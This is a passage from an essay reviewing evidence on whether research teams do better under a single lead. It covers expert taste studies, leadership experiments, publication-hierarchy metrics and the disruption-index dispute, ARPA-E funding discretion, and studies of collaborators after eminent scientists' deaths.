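Yet the experts agreed with each other slightly more than chance would predict. Individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, close to the rate at which reviewers at a large machine-learning conference agree on whether to accept a paper. Five people tossing coins would side with their own majority about 69% of the time, since each person's vote helps to form it. What the experts had in common didn't help them choose the better idea. Wen and colleagues found that they often favored mathematically complex ideas even when those ideas performed worse,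 so a panel whose members share that preference can confidently agree on the wrong choice.

Taking the top-scoring expert on each of the five topics raises accuracy to 60%, but luck inflates this figure because Wen and colleagues identified those experts from the same answers they were scoring. If five people guessed independently at random on nine pairs per topic, the top scorer would average about 69%. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts' answers overlapped, which reduces the benefit of picking the luckiest. Still, 60% is no evidence that each topic had one expert whose judgement the others should have followed. A team that appoints a lead because of a few successful projects has the same problem, usually with fewer than nine results to go on.

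The outcomes were partly predictable, since a language model that Wen and colleagues trained on earlier results picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 pairs. The model's accuracy fell to 64.4% on the experts' 45 pairs, which were harder than average. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy on similar choices could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. Accuracy at the top of that range would be quite useful to a team that runs many experiments.

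The task also covers only part of research taste. The experts were given the goal, the competing methods and the tests, and had to predict which method would perform best. Predicting this resembles the decisions a researcher makes within a project more than the lead's choice of which project to pursue.

### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, studied a judgment closer to choosing a whole project. In an earlier study, they had collected research ideas from human experts and an AI model, and other experts had scored the written ideas. In the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, 19 of them from humans and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the main method.

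A new group of 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished projects. All scores are on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the projects were carried out, reviewers clearly preferred the AI model's ideas. Afterwards, those ideas scored slightly lower than the human ones. With 43 projects, that final difference could be chance, but the fall in the AI ideas' scores was too large to be chance. A team that had chosen projects by their initial ratings would have picked mostly AI ideas and gained nothing from the selection.

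The initial scores were also poor at ranking ideas from the same source. Si and colleagues found that the correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 means the scores rise together perfectly and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. These estimates are rough, because differences between reviewers add noise to both sets of scores and the samples were small. With only 19 human ideas, a true correlation of 0.5 would still be compatible with the human result.

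The reviewers' written comments help explain why the early ratings were misleading. Reviewers often had to assume that a method would work, and one wrote that the paper's value depended entirely on how the experiments turned out. Once there were results, reviewers considered them and also noticed faults they had missed, such as weak comparisons, unsuitable measurements and high computing costs. Some evaluations also changed from what was planned. Six of the AI ideas proposed studies with human evaluators, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues repeated their analysis without those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ones.

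For a small team, this makes a quick trial more attractive than a longer debate over the written plan. A one-day prototype of the kind Perez recommends can show whether a method does anything, so the team can drop an idea that fails before working on it for months. Such trials help a group more than a lead, because a lead can decide without the arguments that the trials replace.

All 43 ideas concerned prompting techniques that one person could test within three months. Reviewers may find it easier or harder to judge work that involves training large models or developing theory. The final scores are also opinions, although the reviewers had the finished paper and its code, so they can't show whether a project mattered five years later.

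### Why citations don't settle it

Researchers can use citations to judge a project's influence without asking a panel. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They define a paper's impact as its expected number of citations over all future years, and test judgement by asking which of two papers has more citations. Both papers in a pair come from the same field and about the same time, so a judge can't score well just by choosing older papers or papers from busier fields.

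The test can only count citations that papers have already received, which favours work that attracts attention quickly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers receive few citations at first and become influential much later. They compared papers linked to the same researcher to reduce the advantage of a famous name, but say that such checks can't remove every bias.

Like any count of papers, citation counts leave out the projects a lead abandoned and don't separate her choice of problem from how well the work was done. They can also favour the wrong choice, because a lead who follows a fashionable topic may collect more citations than one who starts a new area. A safety method that companies use without publishing about it may collect hardly any. Citation counts can therefore show that a team's papers attracted attention, but not how much of that attention was due to the lead's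 taste.

### What a test of leads would need

None of these experiments compared established leads with the people who work for them. The TASTE raters had at most four years' experience and sometimes judged topics outside their specialities. Some experts in Wen and colleagues' study had long publication records, with up to 90 papers, but they spent only minutes on other people's ideas. A lead may think about a problem for weeks, talk to the people who would use the answer, and know what her team can build. Her judgement could therefore be much better than anything these studies measured, though attachment to her own ideas could also make it worse.

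In a direct test, a lead and her colleagues would separately pick the better project in each of a series of pairs. The team would then have to carry out both projects in each pair, because dropping the less popular one would hide the cases in which everybody was wrong. If the lead is right 75% of the time and her colleagues' vote 65% of the time, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 330 pairs. At 103 hours per project, the average in Si and colleagues' study, the work would take about 68,000 hours, or more than thirty person-years.

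AI agents could make the experiments cheaper, and several teams could pool their results. A single team can start more simply by having everyone write down a prediction before each experiment and a preference before each choice of project. After a few months, it would have hundreds of predictions to check but only a handful of results on project choices.

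## Experiments on groups with and without a leader

Experiments that vary leadership have used short tasks, mostly of an hour or less. They can measure how much a leader speeds up a team, but the leader hardly ever chooses what the team works on. Nobody has run a large experiment that gave some research teams a lead, left others without one and compared their results a year later.

### Asking a team to choose a leader

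*The Value of Leadership* (Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues, 2022) studied 281 teams of customers at an escape-room business in Munich. Each team had 60 minutes to find clues, combine them and work out a final code. The teams averaged between four and five members, and about three-quarters were private groups rather than company outings.

On randomly chosen days, staff told every team that a good team needs a good leader and advised it to pick one before starting. On other days they didn't. Of the 186 teams that received the advice, 63% solved the room in time, compared with 44% of the 95 teams that didn't. If each team counts as an independent observation, the true difference could be about 7 to 31 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because the experimenters randomized by day rather than by team, and the study covered about fifty days at most. Still, the 19-point difference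 is large. In an earlier escape-room experiment, a €50 bonus for finishing within 45 minutes raised the completion rate by about 10 points.

The time saved was more modest. Average time left on the clock rose from 3 minutes 10 seconds to 5 minutes 29 seconds. If that average counts failed teams as having no time left, successful teams had about 7 minutes left without the advice and just under 9 with it. Many teams were close to solving the room when the hour ran out, so a couple of minutes decided whether they succeeded, whereas finishing 4% sooner rarely makes that much difference to a research team.

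Research assistants watched the teams on video without sound. In teams with a leader, members tended to search for information separately more and work together on the same puzzle less. This resembles the invented team that did better only because its researchers could specialise.

Half of the advised teams heard that the leader should motivate them and half that the leader should coordinate them, and both versions helped about equally. The short speech alone may have raised everyone's effort. The leaders had no formal authority, so their friends could ignore them. The experiment therefore supports having someone coordinate the work, which gives that person less power than deciding alone would.

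Teams could ask for up to five hints, and those with the advice did not ask for more than teams without it. Englmaier and colleagues interpret this as a sign that leadership didn't make solutions less original. But each room has an intended solution, so a team that needs no hints has done well but has not necessarily been original.

### How much it matters who is in charge

In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory experiment with 555 people to test how much the choice of manager matters to a team. They first tested how well each person did the work alone, then formed teams of one manager and two workers. Each manager led four randomly assigned teams in turn. The researchers counted a manager as good if their teams consistently produced more than the members' individual scores predicted.

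A manager one standard deviation above average (better than about 84% of managers) raised team performance by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a team from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Including the manager's own ability at the task raises the effect to 0.28, compared with 0.26 for a one-standard-deviation rise in the workers' average ability. In this task, the choice of manager mattered about as much as the choice of both workers together.

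The good managers checked whether anyone was dealing with bottlenecks, gave people tasks that suited them and kept them motivated. They made about half as many monitoring errors as the others. Fluid intelligence and economic decision-making skill predicted success, while personality and demographic characteristics predicted little. Economic decision-making skill here means dividing limited attention well between competing uses, which a lead who directs four groups at once also has to do.

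Weidmann and colleagues also asked everyone how much they wanted to be the manager, on a scale from 1 to 10. In half of the groups the keenest person got the job, and in the other half the manager was picked by lottery. The groups with keen managers did 0.1 standard deviations worse, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 46th percentile. People who wanted the job tended to overrate their social skills, and among the keen managers, those who rated their own social skills highest performed worse.

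The founders of small safety labs also put themselves forward, but unlike these participants, they have to persuade a funder to pay for the lab and researchers to join it. Starting a lab can also take years, whereas choosing 10 on a questionnaire takes no effort. The result is therefore a weak reason to distrust founders, though it suggests that wanting to lead is poor evidence of being good at it. The experiment also can't show whether a team needs a manager, because every team in it had one.

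### Hierarchy across thousands of teams

In contrast to the escape-room result, *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018), a statistical summary of earlier research, found that more hierarchical teams tended to perform slightly worse. Across 54 studies and 13,914 teams, the correlation between hierarchy and performance was −0.08. At that correlation, a team from the more hierarchical half would have about a 47% chance of performing above the median, compared with 53% for a team from the other half. The correlation between hierarchy and viability, a team's capacity to keep working together, was −0.11.

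Much of the harm from hierarchy came through conflict. Hierarchy was linked to worse performance especially in teams whose members came and went, had different skills, or could move up or down the ranking. A thirteen-week research team is short-lived and often mixes skills, which should make hierarchy more harmful. But nobody expects to take the lead's place in that time, which removes one common reason for conflict.

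The average covers many kinds of hierarchy, including differences in status between people who all have a say. Greer and colleagues later corrected their classification of one study, which changed some estimates of when hierarchy helps or hurts. After the correction, only one study in their data measured whether influence runs strictly downwards without loops, which is probably the measure closest to concentrated direction. Teams that perform badly may also become more hierarchical as someone steps in to rescue them, and a correlation can't rule this out.

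Similar doubts apply to the evidence for sharing the lead's role. *A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations* reports that teams with more shared leadership performed better, across 50 estimates from 3,198 teams, but teams that are already doing well may find it easier to share leadership.

These results can all be true. The escape-room teams chose their own leaders for an hour, with no pay, promotion or authorship at stake, so they could benefit from coordination without much of the conflict that rank creates in lasting teams.

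### Generating ideas and selecting them

Hierarchy may also help with some parts of the work and harm others. Keum and See (2017), in *The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection*, cite evidence that teams with more hierarchy tend to do better in basketball, where players depend heavily on each other, and worse in baseball, where they work more independently. They then tested whether the effects of hierarchy also differ between generating ideas and selecting the best ones.

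The participants were 101 adults recruited online and paid $1.50 each. Everyone imagined being a junior manager. One group saw an organisation chart with a vice president at the top who would judge their work, while the other saw a chart of equals who would judge it. Participants listed ideas for protecting the environment, then chose the best five from a pool of their own ideas and 20 others that supposedly came from coworkers. The last row of the table is calculated from the averages.

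| | With a boss | Among equals |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47 | 54 |
| Ideas generated per person | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Own ideas among the five chosen | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Own ideas expected if they chose at random | 1.3 | 1.4 |

People with a boss generated about 14% fewer ideas than people in groups of equals, but the ideas were of similar quality. The ideas they chose were slightly more original, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and no less feasible. Keum and See attribute the better choices to people with a boss favoring their own ideas less. Participants favored their own ideas most when picking their top choice. In groups of equals, a participant's own idea had about three times the odds of a coworker's idea of being the top choice, even after adjusting for how highly the participant rated each idea. In groups with a boss, the two had almost the same odds.

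The evidence is fairly weak. Keum and See used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and make it easier to reach statistical significance. Under a two-tailed test, the difference in the originality of the chosen ideas would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The participants' boss was also fictional and appeared only on the chart.

Keum and See looked for the same pattern in three years of sales from 16 fashion brands owned by one company. Thirteen designers rated how hierarchical the brands were, for instance whether designers had to ask their boss before doing almost anything. For basic clothes, where designers mostly select from past designs, each extra point on the five-point hierarchy scale was associated with sales about 3 percentage points closer to target. For trendy clothes planned months ahead, where designers mostly need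 new ideas, it was associated with a drop of about 1 point. When designers could wait to see the season's trends and pick among them, more hierarchical brands did almost 10 points better.

There are only 16 brands, and they differ in other ways too. But better managers should have improved a brand's results with both basic and trendy clothes, so a difference in management quality doesn't easily explain the reversal. For trendy clothes planned ahead, each extra point of hierarchy also went with about a third lower odds of a hit and 13% lower odds of a miss. That would be a bad trade for a research team that hopes one success will make up for many failures.

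### When the lead judges her own proposals

The people who selected better in the experiment were junior managers who expected somebody above them to judge their choices. The lead of a small team is in the position of the boss. Her researchers may hold back ideas because of her, and nobody above her discourages her from favouring her own. It therefore doesn't follow from the experiment that a research team should let everyone propose ideas and then have the lead select.

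Suppose the lead and her four researchers have three ideas each, all equally promising. Without favouritism, she would pick one of her own 20% of the time. If she gave her own ideas three times the weight of the others, as participants in groups of equals roughly did for their first choice, she would pick one of hers 43% of the time. This is an extrapolation, since Keum and See tested nobody in her position. The extra weight would also do the team no harm if her ideas really were that much better, and she may be the lead because they are.

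In a team of equals, everyone may favour their own ideas, and this may account for much of the time they spend negotiating. A lead who decides quickly ends the argument but may still favour their own ideas. A person could have a good reason to do so, because they will work harder on an idea of their own. That reason applies less to a lead whose researchers do most of the work.

A lead who only selects among other people's proposals avoids the problem, but the team loses her ideas. The team could instead let her both propose and select, but have the researchers write down their proposals before they hear hers and ask someone outside the team to compare her favourite with the best of theirs. Keum and See describe a similar division at the design firm IDEO, where people post ideas anonymously before a senior consultant moderates an open discussion and a vote.

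### Several short discussions instead of one judge

Small discussion groups are another way to avoid depending on one person. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question. Then they formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions.

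The average of four groups' answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Little of this improvement came from having a second try, since people improved by less than 3% on questions they hadn't discussed. In a smaller experiment with 100 students, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. The groups' answers were more accurate than those of their most confident members. This is some evidence against following the most confident person, but a lead with a proven record may be a better judge than the most confident member of a random group of five.

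This benefit appeared only with three or more groups, so a single team can't get it. One or two group answers were no more accurate than the average of 5 or 10 separate answers. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but pushed different groups further apart, so averaging across groups could cancel some of their errors. A team of five that debates a question may therefore do no better than one that averages its members' written estimates.

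Several teams could judge each other's decisions without spending much time. If four pairs of outside researchers each discussed a decision for twelve minutes, about as long as the pairs in TASTE spent on each set of proposals, they would use just over an hour and a half of working time in total. The method suits numerical questions, such as how many weeks a project will take or how likely a technique is to work. If one group guesses too high and another too low, their average can be close to the truth, but there is no average to take when two groups prefer different projects.

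Navajas and colleagues restrict their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where people can easily judge whether an answer is right and have no reason to vote strategically. Researchers choosing a project have less to check their answers against, and they may have a personal stake in the choice.

### From sixty minutes to thirteen weeks

An escape-room team is given its problem, so its leader can save time and divide the work but can't show good judgement about which problems to work on. The same is true of the laboratory managers, because the experimenters set their task and measure of success. These studies therefore give some evidence on whether a leader saves time and raises output on a given task, but almost none on whether a lead chooses better projects than the group would.

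Leaders' mistakes also do less harm in an escape room because the puzzles have known answers. If the leader insists on the wrong code, the lock stays shut and the team tries something else a minute later. A research lead who insists on the wrong question may get publishable results for a year, which can hide the mistake. Escape-room teams gain speed by following one person and lose little time to that person's errors, so the experiment probably overstates how much a leader helps a research team.

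An hour-long experiment can also exaggerate the value of a leader's coordination. Strangers in a laboratory don't know who is good at what, and even friends have to sort out their roles in an unfamiliar room. Over thirteen weeks, researchers can work these things out without a leader. A short experiment also misses effects that take longer to appear. A researcher whose suggestions the lead keeps rejecting may stop making them by week six, and a disagreement over credit may surface only when the team starts to write.

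Field data suggest that good management can matter for much longer than an hour. Weidmann and colleagues followed grocery stores in South America for 28 months and estimated that a manager one standard deviation better raised a store's annual sales by about 25%. But a store's sales are available every day, and the company didn't assign its managers at random.

A training programme that already forms thirteen-week teams could run a closer test by letting a lead decide in half the teams and having the other half vote. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the escape rooms, it would need just over 100 teams in each half, or more than 700 participants. It would also need a measure of project success as clear as whether a team escaped the room.

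The existing experiments probably apply best to the last weeks before a deadline, when the team has settled its research question, the remaining tasks are fairly clear, and losing a day can make the paper late. A team of equals could appoint a coordinator for those weeks and still choose its next project together.

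## Publication and grant records of teams with one lead

Unlike the short experiments, publication records cover millions of real research teams over decades. But nobody assigned those teams their structure at random, and a list of authors doesn't show who chose the project.

### Counting leaders from authors' own statements

Some journals require authors to state what each of them did. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) collected 89,575 of these statements from *PLOS ONE*, *PNAS*, *Nature* and *Science*, about two-thirds of them from *PLOS ONE*. They took the 25 most common activities and grouped those that the same authors tended to report together. One group contained conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing. They classed anyone who did any of these as a lead author. The rest had supporting roles, such as performing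 experiments, analysing data or commenting on drafts.

A paper's L-ratio is its number of lead authors divided by its total number of authors. A paper with five authors has an L-ratio of 0.2 if one of them led and 1 if all of them did. A team is tall if its L-ratio is low, and Xu and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.5 when they count tall teams.

Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each author's role. It used information available for almost any paper, such as the length of an author's career and how far the paper's references and topics overlap with the author's earlier work. About one in five of its labels was wrong. An extended version predicted the L-ratio itself, and its predictions correlated at 0.66 with the reported values, accounting for about 44% of the variation. Xu and colleagues then applied the model to 16.4 million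 papers from 1950 to 2015.

Random errors in the predictions would only make real differences between tall and flat teams harder to see. Errors that depend on the authors' careers are a bigger problem. If the model has learned that leaders are usually experienced, it will tend to classify a professor with four students as a tall team, even if the students did much of the thinking. Some apparent effects of hierarchy could then come from mixing one experienced scientist with several beginners.

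### What tall and flat teams publish

Xu and colleagues found that flat teams were more likely to write papers in the most novel 10%, where novelty means combining topics that rarely appear together. Tall teams more often developed existing ideas. To measure this, they used the disruption index with its sign reversed. The index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. If 10 later papers cite only the paper, 5 cite both and 85 cite only its references, *D* is 0.05. A high score is supposed to mean that the paper replaced the work it built on, and a negative score that it developed it.

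Papers from tall teams received more citations in their first ten years but fewer after twenty. The twenty-year result relies on predicted roles, because the oldest contribution statements date from 2003 and the citation data end in 2019. Twenty years is also a very long time in AI safety, where most research on language models is less than ten years old. A funder who looks at a safety team's papers after three years will see them in the period when papers from tall teams are cited more.

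Xu and colleagues found that lead authors were more productive on tall teams and supporting authors were less productive. They measured productivity as the number of papers an author published that year on any team. A lead who supervises six teams gets her name on six papers, while each of her researchers may get only one. She can therefore look very productive even if none of the six teams works faster than a team of equals, so the finding doesn't directly support the popular explanation of small teams' speed.

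### The same scientist on different teams

Xu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and found that a scientist was much more likely to produce disruptive work on a flat team than on a tall team of the same size. This suggests that less original scientists joining tall teams is not the whole reason those teams produce less novel work. *Quantifying Hierarchy in Scientific Teams* (2022), their companion analysis, also adjusted for the field, the authors' career ages, and the number and size of their grants.

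Adding the L-ratio to the statistical models increased the variance they explained by 167% for the development of existing ideas, 121% for early citations and 17% for novelty. These figures must be relative increases, since no model can explain more than 100% of the variance. The companion analysis doesn't give the starting levels, so the absolute increases could be small. For example, if the other variables explained 1% of the variance, an increase of 167% would bring the total to 2.7%.

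Comparing a scientist's own papers with each other removes stable differences in talent, but she may organise different projects differently. She can plan a routine extension of earlier work herself and hand out the tasks, but she may need several people to help her think through a strange new idea. The project would then determine both the structure of the team and the novelty of the paper, and reorganising the team would have little effect on that novelty. Xu and colleagues write that the causality "remains unclear". A leading scientist's sudden death removes her for reasons unrelated to the project, but no similar event turns a tall team into a flat one.

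The companion analysis also found that Nobel laureates were 42.4% more likely than other scientists to have written their first paper on a flat team. Xu and colleagues suggest that young scientists learn more when they think with their mentors as well as work for them. Promising students may also find it easier to join flat teams.

### Who led and who decided

The L-ratio counts authors who conceived or supervised the research, interpreted the results or wrote the paper, and any of them may have lacked the final say. The table shows how an invented team of five would score under different arrangements.

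| How the team works | L-ratio | Who chooses the project |
|---|---|---|
| The lead picks the project, designs it and writes the paper | 0.2 | The lead |
| The lead picks the project, and all five interpret the results and write | 1.0 | The lead |
| The group votes for one member's idea, and that member designs the study and writes the paper | 0.2 | The group |
| All five choose, design and write together | 1.0 | The group |

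The thirteen-week team from the opening example belongs in the second row, because its researchers also interpret results and draft the paper. The advantages of flat teams may therefore apply to many teams where one lead sets the direction. The evidence counts more clearly against leads who do all the interpretation and writing themselves.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, used a narrower measure of leadership that comes closer to identifying who sets a team's direction. In 141,550 papers from PLOS journals, they counted only the authors who "conceived and designed the experiments". They then matched teams of the same size, field and year whose main authors had similar experience. In 4,186 matched pairs, teams in which more than 80% of the authors conceived the work scored about 5 percentile points lower on disruption than teams in which at most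 20% did. Xu and colleagues found the reverse with their broader definition of leadership.

Papers in the group with more conceivers received only 0.9 more citations over five years, against an average of 20 for all papers, and the true difference could be zero. Zhao and colleagues also estimate that citations peak when 70% of the authors help conceive the work. But their estimates imply that going from 20% to 70% raises a paper's citations by only about 4%, and going from 70% to 100% lowers them by a little over 1%. A five-person team would gain very little from changing its structure to reach the peak.

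The two results on disruption are compatible if projects do best when few people conceive them and many interpret the results and write. That would suit a lead who chooses the question and then lets her researchers help interpret the results and write the paper. But neither study tested this combination, and both depend on an index that other researchers dispute.

### The dispute over disruption

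In 2019 Wu, who co-wrote the L-ratio paper, reported with Wang and Evans that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that this result mostly reflects the length of reference lists. If a paper has sixty references, later papers that cite it are more likely to cite one of those references too, which raises *B* and lowers *F*. More references also raise *R*, which pulls the score towards zero. Larger teams cite more references, so their papers score lower even if they are just as disruptive.

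Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. The disruption index then rose with team size instead of falling. They call this a diagnostic check, not a causal estimate, because deleting references also changes which earlier work is used to calculate the index.

They also proposed a new index, which calculates the score against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this index, the mean rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also ranked a prize-winning or similarly honoured paper above an ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the award, compared with 26% to 79% for the original index.

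Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index treats almost every important paper as disruptive. One of their examples is a 1995 paper that reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold state of matter, in sodium soon after another group had produced one in rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index, which fits work that extended an earlier discovery, but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

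The new index can rise with the length of a paper's reference list, partly for arithmetical reasons. This is the opposite of the bias Huang and Xie set out to remove. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a famous paper, and one of its references has only 100 citations. At most 100 papers can cite both, so the famous paper's score against that reference can't fall below 0.8. A long list usually contains many obscure references, and each counts as much as the important ones.

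Lin and colleagues also note that picking out Nobel papers tests for importance, and important papers can either develop or disrupt earlier work. When they used the absolute value of the original index, its success rate rose from 78% to 89%, compared with 97% for the new index.

Huang and Xie find that average disruption falls steeply until papers have about 30 references, while Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend. The best evidence for the reply is a comparison of papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. Papers by several authors were still more likely than papers by one author to be among the 5% that most strongly developed earlier work. The number of references can't explain that difference, but the result concerns extreme papers and is weak evidence about the average one.

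Researchers had earlier disagreed about how long to wait for citations when measuring disruption. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, used a five-year period and found that larger teams scored higher after adjustment. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced the pattern but found that it reversed once papers had ten years or more to collect citations. Huang and Xie have since found that, among papers with matching reference lists, larger teams score higher at every waiting time from two to thirty years.

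This dispute is about team size, which Xu and colleagues held constant when they compared tall and flat teams. But their companion analysis doesn't control for the number of references. If tall teams cite more than flat teams of the same size, longer reference lists could explain part of their lower disruption. Zhao and colleagues did adjust for references, so this problem is less likely to affect their result.

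The finding on novelty avoids the problem because it depends on keywords, but it is also the finding for which the L-ratio added least to the model. The keyword measure is also only a rough guide to important work. Nobel papers were two and a half times as likely as comparable papers to be in the most novel 1%, but more than nine in ten were still outside it.

### Taller since 1950, flatter since 2009

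Xu and colleagues estimate that tall teams produced 50% of papers in 1950 and 70% in 2015. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Large*, used the same definition of leadership and threshold of 0.5, but found far fewer tall teams. They read contribution statements from 150,817 papers in *PNAS* and seven PLOS journals. Tall teams produced 19.9% of the papers from the United States and 45.0% of those from China. Between 2009 and 2016, teams became flatter in all fifteen countries in the study.

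The trends could both be real. A rise over 65 years can include a fall in the last few, and the PLOS and *PNAS* papers come mostly from biology and medicine. Growing teams also push up the long-run figure. At least half the authors of a two-author paper must have led, so a correct L-ratio can't class the pair as tall, and the share of tall teams can rise as groups of five replace pairs. Authors may also have started crediting more people with having "conceived" a study, which would make teams look flatter even if they worked the same way as before.

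The gap between 70% and 20% is harder to explain. It appears even in L-ratios that didn't have to be predicted. Xu and colleagues report an average L-ratio of 0.43 from the statements in *PLOS ONE* and 0.45 from those in *PNAS*. Liu and colleagues find that, outside China, Japan and South Korea, half of papers have an L-ratio above 0.75 and only 20.6% have one below 0.5, so the average must be above 0.52.

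In Zhao and colleagues' data, an average of 54% of a PLOS paper's authors conceived and designed the experiments. Leading includes other work too, so the average L-ratio in those journals should be at least 0.54. The figure of 0.43 therefore looks too low, perhaps because the software that read the statements missed some leading authors or gave them supporting roles. If so, a model trained on those labels would also have overcounted tall teams among the 16.4 million papers.

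This kind of undercount matters less for comparing tall and flat teams. If the software missed leaders about equally often everywhere, it would still rank most teams in the right order. But the estimate that 70% of papers come from tall teams is poor evidence of how common such teams are, and neither set of figures measures how many teams let one person choose the project.

### Programme directors who can overrule reviewers

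Grant records from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy research, come closer to showing one person's choices. Most public funders rank proposals largely by outside experts' scores. At ARPA-E, the law gives programme directors considerable discretion over which projects to recommend, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Directors serve renewable three-year terms and must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

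In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) compared the projects directors selected with those ordinary peer review would have selected. Directors tended to favour proposals that divided reviewers and those that reviewers called "creative". In an earlier version of the work, Kearney (2019) found that directors especially liked divisive proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly.

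Suppose three reviewers give one proposal scores of 3, 3 and 3, and another 5, 2 and 1. The first proposal has the higher average, but a director may fund the second because one expert thinks it is excellent. Funding a proposal on one expert's judgment resembles Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, except that the director must also agree. It suits an agency that hopes one success will make up for many failures.

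The directors' choices led to no significant loss in short-term performance, such as publications and patents. That is encouraging, because riskier projects might produce less in their first years. But it doesn't show that the directors chose better, and these early measures can't show whether any project transformed energy technology. The records also don't show how the rejected proposals would have turned out, so they can't be used to compare the directors' hit rate with the reviewers'.

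An ARPA-E director also has protections that the lead of a small safety team usually lacks. She reads several independent expert opinions before deciding, and she chooses among other people's proposals, so she has less reason to favour her own ideas. Her term ends after three years unless the agency renews it, which limits how long one person's blind spots can shape a programme. The results therefore support having a single decider who gets written advice from people who don't report to her. A lead could copy much of this by asking three outside researchers to score her team's ideas and treating their average score as advisory.

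### What one more principal investigator adds

If a lead's judgement matters as much as the popular explanation implies, adding a lead should raise output more than adding another researcher. In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) studied 398 principal investigators, who head research groups, in the life sciences in the United Kingdom. Larger groups published more papers, but groups twice as large published less than twice as many. Group size was only extremely weakly related to citations and journal prestige.

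Cook and colleagues conclude that funding more principal investigators with small groups would raise productivity, unless a postdoc or PhD student costs less than 20% as much as a principal investigator. This threshold implies that an extra member adds roughly a fifth as much output as an extra principal investigator. Suppose each principal investigator adds five papers, each member adds one, and a member costs half as much as a principal investigator. For the same money, a funder could support one principal investigator and eight members, producing 13 papers, or two principal investigators and six members, producing 16.

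The calculation favours more groups over bigger ones, much as Brooks proposed many surgeons for a large software project. It doesn't show that principal investigators contribute mainly through their choice of problems, because they also have more experience than their students, raise money and bring in collaborators. Their names usually go on the group's papers regardless of who had the idea, so some of their apparent contribution may belong to other people. Every group in these records has a head, so the records can't show what would happen if the same people chose their projects together.

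For a safety organisation, the 20% threshold is quite low, since a full-time researcher's salary is usually more than a fifth of the lead's. On these figures, a team of twelve under one lead should consider splitting into three groups of four. But the estimate assumes that the new leads would be as good as the existing ones. An organisation that promotes two researchers to lead groups loses some of their research time and may get leads who have never chosen a project.

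## What happens to collaborators when a leading researcher dies

It is hard to tell from publication records how much of a team's work is due to its lead and how much to the researchers she attracts. When a lead dies unexpectedly, those researchers remain, so economists have used such deaths to estimate how much one person adds to other people's work.

### How a death can serve as an experiment

Sudden deaths are a better test of a lead's effect on a team than resignations, because an event like a fatal heart attack has little to do with how the research is going. A lead may resign because the team is already failing, which makes her departure look more harmful than it was, or she may wait until the team can manage without her, which makes it look less harmful.

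The collaborators' output would have changed even without the death, as they aged, won grants or took on administrative work. Economists therefore pair each collaborator with a similar person whose own eminent colleague survived. Suppose a collaborator publishes 4 papers a year before the death and 3.6 afterwards, while her match goes from 4 to 3.9 over the same period. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a loss of 0.3 papers a year, or about 8%. The estimate is right only if the output of both would have changed by the same amount without the death. Similar trends beforehand make that more believable but can't prove it.

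The estimate also combines the effects of losing everything the researcher supplied, including ideas, technical skill, contacts and encouragement. To separate these effects, economists have to compare collaborators who relied on the researcher in different ways.

### Coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) began with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession. Of the 248 who had died at 67 or younger while still active in research, it studied the 112 whose deaths were sudden. On average, these scientists had each published 140 papers and had 47 identifiable coauthors.

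The study followed 5,267 US medical school faculty members who had coauthored papers with a star who died. It matched 96% of them with coauthors of surviving stars who had similar career lengths, past output and histories of working with their star. Azoulay and colleagues weighted each paper by how often other researchers cite articles in its journal.

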